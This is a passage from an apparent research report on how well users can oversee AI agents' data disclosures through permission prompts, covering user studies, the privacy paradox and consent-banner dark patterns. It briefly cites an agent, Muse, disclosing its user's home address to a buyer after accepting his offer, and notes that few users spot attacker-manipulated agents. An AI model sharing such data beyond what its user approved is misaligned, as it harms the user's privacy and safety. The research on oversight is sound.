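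Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the user still misses some unwanted disclosures and also pays for the interruption, so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*. The prompt is worth its cost when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one disclosure in a hundred is unwanted (*p* = 0.01), that each unwanted disclosure does $50 of harm, and that an interruption costs 5.6 cents, or ten seconds at $20 an hour. The values of *q* below come from the experiments, most of them from the coding test, which did not involve disclosures.

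| Source of *q* | *q* | Expected harm prevented per prompt | Gain or loss after the 5.6-cent cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | 8.5 cents | +2.9 cents |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 6.8 cents | +1.2 cents |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2.5 cents | −3.1 cents |
| Yan, 18 prompts in plain language | 59.6% | 29.8 cents | +24.2 cents |

With these assumptions, a prompt is worth showing if the user catches at least 11.2% of unwanted disclosures. The same prompt can therefore be worth showing in the morning but not in the afternoon, if the user's catch rate has fallen below that threshold by then.

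The ten seconds seem about right, since Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. But this leaves out the time to return to whatever the prompt interrupted. The formula also assumes that people never refuse a disclosure they need, whereas Yan's participants blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. If each mistaken refusal cost the user $1, the average cost of a prompt would roughly double to 11.4 cents. The average tester's 6.8 cents would no longer cover that cost, though the 29.8 cents from Yan's experiment still would.

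The size of the harm matters just as much. When users catch only 5% of unwanted disclosures, a prompt that costs the original 5.6 cents is worth showing only if the harm exceeds $112. Many people would put the harm of a stranger arriving at their home at night above that figure, but not the harm of a shop learning their shoe size. If people also look more closely when they can see that the stakes are high, as Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they do, prompts about serious disclosures are worth more than the table indicates.

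Prompts also affect one another, which the formula for a single prompt leaves out. Suppose an agent has 20 questions worth asking, and *q* is 17% for a fresh user. If the agent first asks 50 trivial questions and *q* falls to 5%, as it did in the coding test, each of the 20 prevents 2.5 cents of expected harm instead of 8.5. The trivial questions would then cost the user $2.80 in time and another $1.20 in expected harm from unwanted disclosures that a fresh user would have caught.

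## Whether people can judge a single disclosure

Someone who reads every prompt can still give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent asks to send a passport number to a travel site. The site may need the number for an international flight but not for a domestic one, and a traveller who doesn't know this can only guess. To judge such a request, people need a rough idea of what the task requires and what might happen if the agent shares the data.

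### Telling needed data from needless data

Wu and colleagues tested how well people judge single disclosures in a user study for their 2025 work on automating permissions. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants, and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants used a custom website to help train an imaginary future personal assistant. They answered 5 questions about which tools and data the assistant would need for a request, and another 20 about whether it could share particular data with a tool. For the sharing questions, they could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

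The requests came from eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Five of the 20 permission questions included data that the tool did not need. The study design gave participants good reason to watch for unnecessary data. Wu and colleagues first asked them about their privacy concerns, which tends to make people more careful, and every permission question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

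Over-permissioning means sharing an item the task does not need, and under-permissioning means withholding one it does need. At least once, 97.0% of participants over-permissioned and 91.1% under-permissioned. Nobody got every item right, and 18.7% got at least 90% right.

The 3.0% figure shows that almost nobody was completely reliable, but not how often a typical participant erred, because a single slip in the whole session put someone among the other 97%. If the five seeded questions contained one unneeded item each, someone who had a 50% chance of refusing each item would refuse all five about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If there were ten unneeded items, someone who had a 70% chance of refusing each would refuse all ten about as often (0.7 to the tenth power is 2.8%).

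Participants' accuracy varied widely by item. When a request involved a workspace name, a label used by the office chat service Slack, they over-permissioned 88.9% of the time, probably because they were unsure whether the tool needed it. They were far more careful with items they recognised as sensitive. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the tool needed them, and they often refused to share passport information (54.0%) or a child's name (65.1%). They made the appropriate choice about meeting details 98.4% of the time. People seem much better at recognising sensitive data than at judging which data a tool needs.

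Wu and colleagues also compared what participants believed a request needed with what it actually needed. The table shows how often participants shared an item in each case.

| | Participant thought it was needed | Participant thought it was not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool needed the item | 89% | 67% |
| The tool did not need the item | 78% | 38% |

When participants thought an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. That may be true, but the table sorts items by what participants believed, without showing where those beliefs came from. Some participants may have trusted the agent's request, while others may have already misunderstood how a banking or travel service works.

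In either case, a prompt that corrected the belief could help a great deal, since participants shared unneeded items about half as often when they knew the items were unneeded. But even then they shared 38% of them, so a prompt would not solve the whole problem.

Participants did notice some of the needless data. The share who never chose "never share" fell from 32% on questions without needless data to 21.2% on questions seeded with it, while the share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. The rise may partly reflect the smaller number of seeded questions, which gave people fewer chances to choose any particular option. But having fewer chances would also have raised the share who never chose "never share", and that share fell.

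### Who decides what is appropriate

All these error rates depend on a list Wu and colleagues made of what each of 21 tools does and what data it needs. They counted an answer as appropriate if it matched the list. This measures whether a disclosure was necessary for the task, which is not quite the same as whether the user would want it on reflection.

Someone who won't let an agent pass a social security number to a tax service has under-permissioned, according to the list, but they may have understood the request and decided to enter the number themselves. Wu and colleagues accept that some refusals were probably deliberate. Half of the participants who withheld an account password had named finance as a domain where privacy worried them, as had 37% of those who withheld a social security number. Some refusals wouldn't necessarily stop the task, since a made-up name could sometimes replace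 a child's real one.

The same doubt applies to over-permissioning. A person who shares an unneeded workspace name may not care who knows it, which might explain some of the 38% in the table. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for people who would have refused had they known the tool didn't need the item.

### Approving a reply that gives too much away

One way around this problem is to let each participant set the standard. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) did this with 300 American adults in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. Each participant worked through one of six scenarios, such as answering their mother's question about how work is going or posting a personal update to colleagues on Slack. They received fictional notes, messages or calendar entries and wrote the reply or post themselves.

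Participants then read an agent's version. Zhang, Guo and Li had picked versions that disclosed every sensitive item in the scenario, such as confidential work information in the reply to the mother and the user's money troubles in the Slack post. Participants said whether they preferred their own version, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The survey had not mentioned privacy up to this point.

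The researchers listed the sensitive items only afterwards, explaining what kind of information each one was, who would receive it and whose privacy it affected. Each participant rated how harmful disclosing each item would be. A disclosure counted as a leak only if that participant had rated it at least "somewhat harmful".

Almost half of the participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. In their own versions, participants disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. In the versions they accepted, the average was 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both are good" does not count as accepting the agent's version. The higher figure is probably closer to what would happen with a permission prompt, because someone who thinks the agent's message is good has no reason to block it.

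Zhang, Guo and Li sorted the participants into six groups, apart from four people who fitted none of them.

| Version they favoured, and why | What they thought once they knew what the agent had disclosed | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own, citing privacy | Harmful | 85 (28.3%) |
| Their own, often because it sounded like them | Harmful | 38 (12.7%) |
| Their own, often because it sounded like them | Not harmful | 22 (7.3%) |
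| The agent's or both, mainly because it was useful | Harmful | 64 (21.3%) |
| The agent's or both, mainly because it was useful | Not harmful | 58 (19.3%) |
| Mixed | Harmful, but they had disclosed the same items themselves | 29 (9.7%) |

About 27% of participants saw no harm in any of the listed items, so by their own standard they made no mistake in approving them. The clearest failures came from the 64 people who accepted the agent's version and then rated what it disclosed as harmful. In their own versions, they had disclosed only 9.6% of the items they considered harmful, so they could evidently withhold such information when writing but didn't notice when the agent disclosed it. More than half of them had praised the agent's version for its extra detail, which included some of the information they rated as harmful.

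The 38 people who preferred their own version and later saw harm in the agent's avoided that harm mostly by luck, since none had mentioned privacy when explaining their choice. The agent's versions came from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, and these people might well have preferred the agent's version if it had sounded more like their own writing. Newer models may also leak less, but that protection wouldn't depend on people's judgment.

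The 55.0% warrants caution because the data was fictional and participants chose between whole messages, so a well-written one could win despite a detail they disliked. They also rated the harm after the survey had singled out the sensitive items, which may have made those items seem worse. On the other hand, everyone had first written their own version. Zhang, Guo and Li point out that this probably made participants think harder about the content than someone who just receives an agent's draft.

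Their study also found that participants' own versions disclosed 26.5% of the sensitive items when judged by general privacy norms, but 15.7% when judged by the participants' own ratings. The gap was widest for a book editor posting literary news, at 23% and 2%. The list based on general norms was also incomplete, since 64 participants marked information as harmful that the researchers had not listed. These results make it more likely that some of the errors in Wu and colleagues' study were real differences in preference.

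### What a better prompt can add

More people raised privacy concerns after someone explained the disclosure to them. In Zhang, Guo and Li's study, 15.3% of participants raised privacy concerns about such agents before reading the agent's version, and 36.7% did after reading it and learning what it disclosed to whom. No comparison group saw only the agent's version, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the explanation.

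Highlighting the exact words that are sensitive seems promising. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes ten people who used a chatbot with and without a panel that stopped their messages and highlighted sensitive details. Without the panel, eight gave no sign of thinking about protecting such details. When nine tried to send sensitive information with the panel on, three anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. But participants made little effort to protect details that the panel missed, so they may have been relying on the panel more than improving their own judgement.

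A larger experiment more closely resembles how an agent would be used in practice. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people for real information about themselves, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. For 150 of them, the agent had access to all of this information, including what they wanted to keep private.

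Only 62.7% of these 150 people recognised that the agent's messages contained information they had themselves marked as sensitive. The rate depended slightly on how the agent asked:

- 68% recognised a leak when the agent asked for approval only after a detector had found sensitive content.
- 62% did when they had to approve every message.
- 58% did when the agent sent everything without asking.

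Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking only at risky moments makes people better overseers. The evidence is thin, because the percentages correspond to 34, 31 and 29 people in groups of 50, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. The overall failure rate is much more informative. Participants had decided for themselves what was sensitive only a few minutes earlier, yet 19 of the 50 who approved every message failed to recognise the leak.

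Asking only at risky moments also depends on how well the detector spots them. It raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 disclosures, or about one in six. An agent that relies on such a detector would send the missed disclosures without asking the user.

Yan found no benefit from filtering out routine prompts. In a second group of 44 people, an automatic reviewer approved eight routine actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. Seven of the 10 were for actions nobody had requested, and participants approved 46.1% of these, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Both groups read the same description of each action. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore not be enough unless they can also see why a particular prompt deserves suspicion.

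Most people don't notice a problem when an attacker has manipulated the agent, even with an explicit alert. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that 8.6% of people noticed something wrong after a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them.

Naming the recipient makes people feel better informed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 16 people compared two kinds of prompt. When an agent tried to email a financial report, for instance, the plain prompt only let users allow or refuse the email tool, once or always. The detailed one let them choose which files the agent could attach and who could receive them. On a five-point scale, participants gave the detailed prompts a median of 5 for informed consent and the plain ones 4. For confidence about what they had permitted, the medians were 5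 and 3.

This is encouraging, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether participants refused more of the right requests. A prompt could make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. Yan's participants reported a similarly high sense of control under every permission design, even though some designs stopped more unrequested actions than others.

Stating the purpose can also change people's answers. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports interviews with older adults about voice apps. One woman first thought the maker of a stretching app had no business knowing when she exercised. She changed her mind when a card prompted her to consider that this information might help the company create more exercises.

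That was better judgement only if the company would really use the data in this way. The party that wants the data often supplies the purpose, and a plausible reason can make a needless request look necessary. In Yan's simulation, for example, the reason given for reading recent bank transactions was to help with a travel budget, though nobody had asked the agent for help with one.

A stated purpose is most useful when the user or the system can check it against the task. In the keyboard sale, "send your home address to this buyer to arrange a pickup" would have been accurate, but Robb also needed to know that Muse had already accepted the man's offer and that the man might turn up that evening. A prompt could have included both facts, but it would have taken longer to read.

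## Whether people have a settled preference to report

Suppose Muse had shown Robb a full prompt that evening, and he had read and understood it. His answer could still guide the agent only if he had some view about giving this buyer his address. Economists usually assume that people have such preferences and reveal them through their choices. Research on privacy makes this harder to assume, because people who express strong concern often give their data away readily, a pattern called the privacy paradox. If it means that people have no real preference, they cannot report one by clicking.

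### What people say and what they give away

In *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) invited people, nearly all of them students, to shop for a camera or a winter jacket in an experimental online store in Berlin. The shoppers spent their own money and had a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. Before shopping, they completed a questionnaire about privacy and signed a statement about who would receive their data. For more than half of them, the recipient was an anonymous entity whose plans the researchers said they did not know.

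A shopping assistant called Luci then asked each person for a home address, without giving a reason. Next it asked 56 multiple-choice questions, some of which had little to do with shopping, such as how photogenic the person was. The 171 people in the analysis answered about 86% of the questions on average, and 37% gave their address. The table groups them by what they had said about privacy beforehand. The last column shows how many reached the highest of three levels of disclosure to Luci, a measure that gave more weight to intrusive and irrelevant questions.

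| Stated concern | People | Left a home address | Highest level of disclosure to Luci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Mainly about profiling | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| Mainly about being identified | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| About both | 50 | 26% | 78% |

Spiekermann and colleagues concluded that most people did not live up to their stated preferences. The conversation with Luci supports this conclusion, since 78% of the most worried group told her nearly everything. But people's stated worry does seem related to whether they left their addresses. The least worried people did so about two and a half times as often as the most worried, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

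The address page was also the part of the experiment most like a permission prompt. It asked for one item, had separate buttons for saving the address and for continuing without it, and carried no penalty for refusing. Luci's questions came one after another during a task that people wanted to finish, and the researchers had told them that the search engine needed truthful answers to work. An agent's disclosures usually arise during a task too, so the experiment gives more reason for concern about an agent that collects details as it goes along than about one that stops and asks.

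It still compared general concern with particular disclosures. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007), whose article made the term "privacy paradox" common, asked about particular disclosures instead. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) reports that they first asked students whether they would be willing to disclose specific pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for the same kinds of information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would.

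In a second study with the same design, people who saw more risk said they would disclose less, but the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that trust would explain what people actually disclosed. People may weigh risk when they imagine a request and think about other things when somebody is waiting for an answer. Setting a standing rule resembles answering an imagined request, while responding to a permission prompt resembles answering a real one. It isn't obvious which is closer to what a person would want on reflection.

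In a German field experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012), people bought a DVD from one of two almost identical online stores. One asked for their income and date of birth, the other for their favourite colour and year of birth. When the first store was a euro cheaper, nearly everyone chose it, although 75% of participants said they had a strong interest in data protection.

Someone who chose to save a euro may simply have thought their income was not much of a secret. The result at equal prices is more puzzling, because even a slight preference for privacy should have sent people to the store that asked for less, but they bought from the two equally often. Either they did not care or they did not compare the forms. Another experiment that Kokolakis reviews makes the second explanation plausible. Privacy-conscious smartphone users were willing to pay $1.50 extra for an app that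 requested less data, but only when they saw the apps' permissions side by side.

Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) tested another small reward at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had offered Bitcoin to all 4,494 of its undergraduates. During sign-up, they asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a pizza for answering. Students could protect their friends by entering invalid addresses, and the pizza sharply reduced the share who did so. The published version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), also reports that more information about the trade-offs did not make students' choices fit their stated preferences any better.

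In the pizza study, students traded away their friends' contact details. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what they would accept for their own details, although it is often cited to show how little people want in return for their privacy.

### Prices that depend on the starting point

Someone who gives up data for a small reward may have a stable preference and just not value that data much. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, describes a similar argument by the law professor James Cooper, who holds that surveys show only that privacy has some value, and that policymakers need to know what people will trade it for. This argument assumes that people value their privacy fairly consistently, but several experiments suggest that many do not.

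In *What is Privacy Worth*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers in a mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 gift card that would link purchases to their names. Each shopper could then swap for the other card, so all of them faced the same choice of whether keeping their purchases anonymous was worth $2.

Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the identified card swapped it for the anonymous one. Since shoppers received their cards at random, the two groups should have had similar preferences, so at least 42% of shoppers would have chosen differently had they started with the other card. In two more groups, shoppers chose between the cards without receiving one first, and 42.2% took the anonymous card when it was listed first, compared with 26.7% when it was listed second.

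Some of this is presumably inertia. Swapping takes a little effort, and a shopper who hardly cares about $2 or about anonymity will keep what they have. People also ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug, as Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) explain. But the effect seems unusually large for privacy. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), whom Solove cites, found that people would pay $5 a month for data privacy but demand $80 a month to give it up.

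Other estimates vary just as much. Participants in one experiment rarely paid even 25 cents to protect their information. Spanish internet users valued their browsing history at about €7. In an auction, people asked an average of $57.56 to reveal their age and $74.06 to reveal their weight. These studies involved different data, buyers and methods, so the differences are unsurprising, but the figures give a designer little idea of what a typical disclosure is worth to a user.

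The starting point matters for agents too. When an agent asks before disclosing data, the data starts out private and the user decides whether to give that up. If a setting already permits sharing, the user must act to get privacy back, like the shopper with the identified card. If the pattern in the mall carried over, the same user might refuse the prompt and leave the setting on, and neither choice would be good evidence of a preference that existed beforehand.

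Privacy notices can have similarly unstable effects. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues showed people notices describing how their answers to personal questions would be protected. How much people disclosed depended on whether the protection had become better or worse since an earlier round, even when its level was the same. In a second experiment, a notice describing greater risk made people disclose less, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions cancelled the effect. The delay is much longer when an agent explains its data practices during setup and makes a disclosure an hour later.

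### Comparing a general worry with a particular choice

Solove argues that the privacy paradox does not exist, because surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while the experiments record decisions about the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient. A person can sincerely value privacy highly and still judge, correctly or not, that a DVD store is unlikely to do much with information about their income.

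His second point is that privacy covers much more than secrecy. Someone who gives a shop their address has not agreed to let the shop sell it, publish it or keep it forever, and may care a great deal about all three. Commentators who treat every disclosure as a surrender of privacy would wrongly call this person inconsistent.

This argument explains the Berlin experiment and the German DVD stores fairly well, because both compared particular choices with broad statements. It explains the gift cards less well, because the data, the recipient and the price were all the same and only the starting card changed. It also does not fully explain why Norberg's students gave away kinds of information they had said they would withhold, though being asked about an imagined request is still different from receiving a real one. Solove accepts that both attitudes and behaviour are malleable, so he is not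 claiming that a stable preference lies beneath them.

Privacy concern predicts behaviour weakly, as it should if he is right about general and particular questions. *Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with more than 75,000 participants. More concerned people shared somewhat less, used online services somewhat less and took more protective measures, but concern did not predict whether they used social networks.

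For *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte interviewed 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart. People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less information, and people also shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual. The second result matters more here because comparing people with themselves rules out explanations that stay the same over the period, such as age or personality. But higher concern in one interview did not predict less sharing six months later.

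These results contradict the claim that privacy concern is unrelated to behaviour, but concern is still a poor predictor of any single decision to share. An illustrative correlation of 0.15 would account for about 2% (0.15 squared) of the variation in how much people share. An agent told only that its user is "very concerned about privacy" would have almost no basis for deciding whether to send the address.

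More specific questions might do better. Lancelot Miltgen, Crossler and Mahid surveyed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and found that general and specific measures of people's intention to disclose gave different results. Kokolakis likewise distinguishes privacy concerns, which can be quite generic, from attitudes towards a specific behaviour, and attributes the field's conflicting findings partly to studies measuring different things.

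### A test of consistency

Most of these studies compare what people say with what they do. *Revealed Privacy Preferences* (Lee and Weber, 2025) instead compares each person's choices with one another. Subjects repeatedly divided a limited amount of privacy between two pieces of personal information. The researchers then used a standard test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, to check whether a single ranking could explain all of a person's choices.

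In a hypothetical test of this kind, someone has 10 points to spend on keeping their income and weight private, and the number of points needed for each level of privacy changes between rounds.

| Round | Price per level | Choice | Cost of that choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Income 1, weight 2 | Income 2, weight 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Income 2, weight 1 | Income 4, weight 2 | 10 | 8 |

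In round 1, this person could have had the combination from round 2 and had two points left to spend on more privacy. They chose the first combination anyway, which implies that they prefer it. In round 2 they did exactly the reverse. No single ranking in which more privacy is better than less can explain both choices, so the person fails the test.

In Lee and Weber's study, 63% of subjects made choices consistent with a rational ranking. That rate is similar to those found in other areas of choice, so privacy does not seem to make people unusually erratic. Still, more than a third were inconsistent, even though the task was simple and had their full attention.

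The test requires less of people than a permission prompt does. Someone who always protected their income first, for no reason, would pass. A person could also pass and still behave like the shoppers with the gift cards, because people who choose consistently under one presentation may choose differently under another.

### Giving in and not knowing

A user may also have a clear preference and not bother to state it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reports a survey of about 1,500 American adults, 91% of whom rejected the idea that a discount is a fair exchange for letting companies collect information about them without their knowledge. The researchers classed 58% as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

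Solove considers this rational. People would have to keep making decisions about thousands of organisations without being able to find out how those organisations will combine the data over the years. If nine shops already hold someone's address, refusing a tenth may change very little. When a resigned user clicks "allow", the click reflects a belief about whether refusal works rather than a preference about sharing the data.

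Users are probably less resigned about some of an agent's disclosures than about advertising. The buyer of Robb's keyboard did not already have Robb's address, so Robb could have kept it from the buyer by refusing. But a user who assumes the agent's developer already has everything may not distinguish carefully between the developer and the buyer.

Behavioural economists have often attributed the privacy paradox to temptation, with people giving too little weight to any harm from disclosing because it comes later than the benefit. Another explanation is that people are responding rationally to not knowing the risk. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used an online field experiment to distinguish between the two and found that uncertainty drives the seemingly paradoxical choices.

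The two explanations would call for different prompts. A pause before the data is sent might help a tempted user, but it would do little for an uncertain one, who would need to learn something about the likely consequences. For many disclosures, nobody could tell them what those are. Svirsky (2018) gives a case in which the explanations are hard to tell apart. Many Facebook users were angry that outside apps could access their data but had not taken the thirty seconds needed to limit this. They might not have cared as much as they said, or they might not have understood how their data was used.

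### Three readings and what they predict

These findings can be read in broadly three ways. People may have no stable preference about most disclosures and make one up when asked. They may have a stable preference that ignorance, haste or resignation keeps them from expressing. Or they may have preferences that change with the recipient, the purpose and the situation, and that look unstable only to someone who ignores these factors. Under each reading, we would expect people to respond differently to a permission prompt.

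| Reading | If only the presentation changes | If the recipient or purpose changes | What a better prompt can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stable preference | Answers often change | Answers change without much of a pattern | Very little, since it has nothing to bring out |
| Stable preference, badly expressed | Answers change, but people correct them once they understand and believe refusal works | Answers change little once the request is clear | A great deal, by informing people and making refusal effective |
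| Preference depends on context | Answers stay the same | Answers change in a regular way | A great deal, by stating the context and asking close to the disclosure |

The gift card experiment is the best evidence for the first reading, because a context-dependent preference should not have varied with which card a shopper happened to receive. The second reading fits the smartphone users who paid extra only when they could compare permissions, and the 64 people in Zhang, Guo and Li's study who accepted an agent's message and then rated what it disclosed as harmful.

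In the phone study by Wijesekera and colleagues, people's answers about the same app and permission agreed much more often when the app's visibility was also the same. *Impacts of Contextualized Communication of Privacy*, a study of online shopping, similarly observes that users seem to decide much more consistently in concrete situations than in advance. This favours asking at the time of disclosure over relying on a rule written during setup.

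Different readings may fit different disclosures. A person might have a firm view about their social security number, a view about their address that depends on who wants it, and no view about a workspace name. If prompted about the workspace name, they would still give an answer, and it would look the same as the others in the agent's records despite being much weaker evidence of a preference.

To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same disclosure more than once, sometimes changing only the presentation and sometimes only the recipient. Most experiments vary only one of the two.

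### What people would let an agent say

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how preferences change with the situation when an agent shares information. The study used 60 scenarios in which someone shares private information in a way that breaks ordinary norms, such as telling a mutual friend about a person's recovery from an abusive relationship. The information was about the sender in 20 scenarios and about somebody else in the other 40.

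For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. Identifiability ranged from an unnamed "friend of mine" to full identification. In the example, the vaguest version mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version includes her name, the park where she jogs and the support meeting she attended.

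The researchers recruited 169 American adults through Prolific in August 2025 and randomly assigned each person one role: sender, recipient or, if the information was about somebody else, its subject. In half the conditions, a person sent the message, and in the other half, the sender's AI assistant sent it automatically. Each participant went through about ten scenarios and marked each scenario's nine versions as acceptable or not. The researchers call each set of nine answers a privacy boundary, and they collected 1,650 of them.

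Participants accepted all nine versions in 15% of cases and none in 13%. In the other 72%, they accepted some and rejected the rest. A prompt that offers only "allow" or "refuse" cannot record which versions a user would accept. With such a prompt, a user who is willing to tell a colleague that they had "a family matter", but not to describe it, must either approve the agent's detailed draft or stop the message.

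People accepted fewer versions as the messages became more detailed or more identifying. Whether they were the sender, recipient or subject of a message did not change how much they accepted overall, but it changed what bothered them. When the information was about the sender, added detail bothered senders more than it bothered recipients. When it was about somebody else, identifying that person bothered senders and subjects about equally, and recipients less.

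Delegation to an AI did not make people more restrictive across the board either. It mainly made them more sensitive to identification. The study's exploratory analysis compared the average acceptance of each version with and without the AI:

- Recipients accepted fully identifying messages about the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when an AI had sent them, and such messages about other people 13 to 15 points less often.
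- Senders sharing their own information accepted two of the three fully identifying versions about 24 points less often.
- When the message was about somebody else who was not identifiable, recipients accepted the two more detailed versions 14 to 16 points *more* often from an AI.
- The subjects of other people's messages showed no significant change.

People who would send a message themselves did not necessarily want an AI to send it for them, so an agent that learns from its user's old emails may misjudge what it is allowed to send.

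Some of the effect may have little to do with privacy, though. In one scenario, the fully identifying version begins "Jane here". A person can say this naturally, but many people would find it odd for software to say it automatically on their behalf. Participants may have objected to the impersonation, especially since a message from someone's own account usually identifies them anyway. The AI also both wrote the message and sent it without review, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have minded an assistant that asked first.

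A general measure of how much privacy people need again predicted only part of their behaviour. When the information was about somebody else, people with a high need for privacy accepted fully identifying versions an estimated 15% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a low need. The two groups accepted versions that identified nobody at almost the same rate, about 72% and 71%. A profile that labelled a user "private" would therefore help with fully identifying messages but not with messages that identify nobody.

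Guo and colleagues also measured how far people's boundaries agreed. Two boundaries from the same person in different scenarios matched on an average of 64% of the nine versions, and no participant gave the same boundary in every scenario. Boundaries from different people in the same scenario and role matched on 59%. Answers chosen by coin toss would match on about half. A person's boundary in one scenario therefore predicts their boundary in another only slightly better than a stranger's boundary in that second scenario does.

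Nobody in the study judged the same scenario twice, so the 64% does not measure how unstable people's preferences are. The remaining 36% mixes real differences between situations with careless or arbitrary answers, in unknown proportions. Detail, identification and role had regular effects, so the answers were far from random, which fits the third reading best. However, participants gave these answers while looking at nine versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and an agent's prompt normally shows only one.

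## How the design of the request changes the answer

Even users with clear preferences can express them only through the words and buttons in a prompt, which someone else has chosen, sometimes to get a particular answer. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice that serves the designer. Most experiments on dark patterns concern cookie banners, because websites present much the same question in many different ways.

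### Ticked boxes and missing buttons

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed each of 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site one of several consent banners between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors would not have known about the study until a survey invitation replaced the banner, after they had answered it or 30 seconds had passed.

One comparison used a cookie banner with a checkbox for each category, such as analytics and marketing. Of the visitors who accepted or declined every category, 83.55% (about 1,153 of 1,380 people) accepted when the site had ticked the boxes in advance, and 0.16% (2 of 1,239) accepted when the boxes started empty. Records of 3 million users from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites, showed a similar gap (98.84% against 5.59%).

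Most people seem to have submitted the banner's default selection, so neither percentage can be the share of visitors who wanted cookies. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because the banner annoyed them and 11 because they wanted to protect their privacy.

Many respondents also expected to lose some or all use of the site if they refused. When Utz and colleagues asked what clicking "Decline" would do, 28 of 94 people thought they would lose access to the site, and another 17 thought parts of it would stop working. Twelve expected the site to carry on as if they had accepted.

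Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested a less blatant design. They had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Each person saw each of eight designs four times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took extra clicks, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

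The sample was small and unusual, with forty people recruited through a mailing list and one researcher's personal network. But each person answered many pop-ups, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 15 points. The design is also common. Only 12.6% of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined on 680 popular British websites showed "accept all" and "reject all" on the same page.

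Adding detail lowered acceptance, by 9 points when the first page listed the purposes of data collection and by 20 points when it listed the companies involved. People used these lists to allow only particular purposes or companies in just 17 of 1,280 answers. Some of the company names were gibberish, so people may have reacted more to a suspicious-looking list than to anything they learned from it.

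### Changing a few words

*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, conducted with CNIL, the French data protection authority. The researchers asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on three fictitious shopping sites and told them it was market research. On the first two sites, each person saw one of six banners. On the third, everyone saw the neutral one, with identical "accept all" and "decline all" buttons.

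| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised on the first site | Refused or customised on the third site | Satisfied with their first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| No "decline" button on the first page | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | Little change | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Traffic-light colours and warning symbols | 38% | 27% | 64% |
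| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |

Refusals increased most when the buttons read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" instead of "accept all" and "decline all". Highlighting "accept" made no detectable difference, perhaps because people already accepted out of habit. Half of those who accepted said afterwards that they had done so out of habit.

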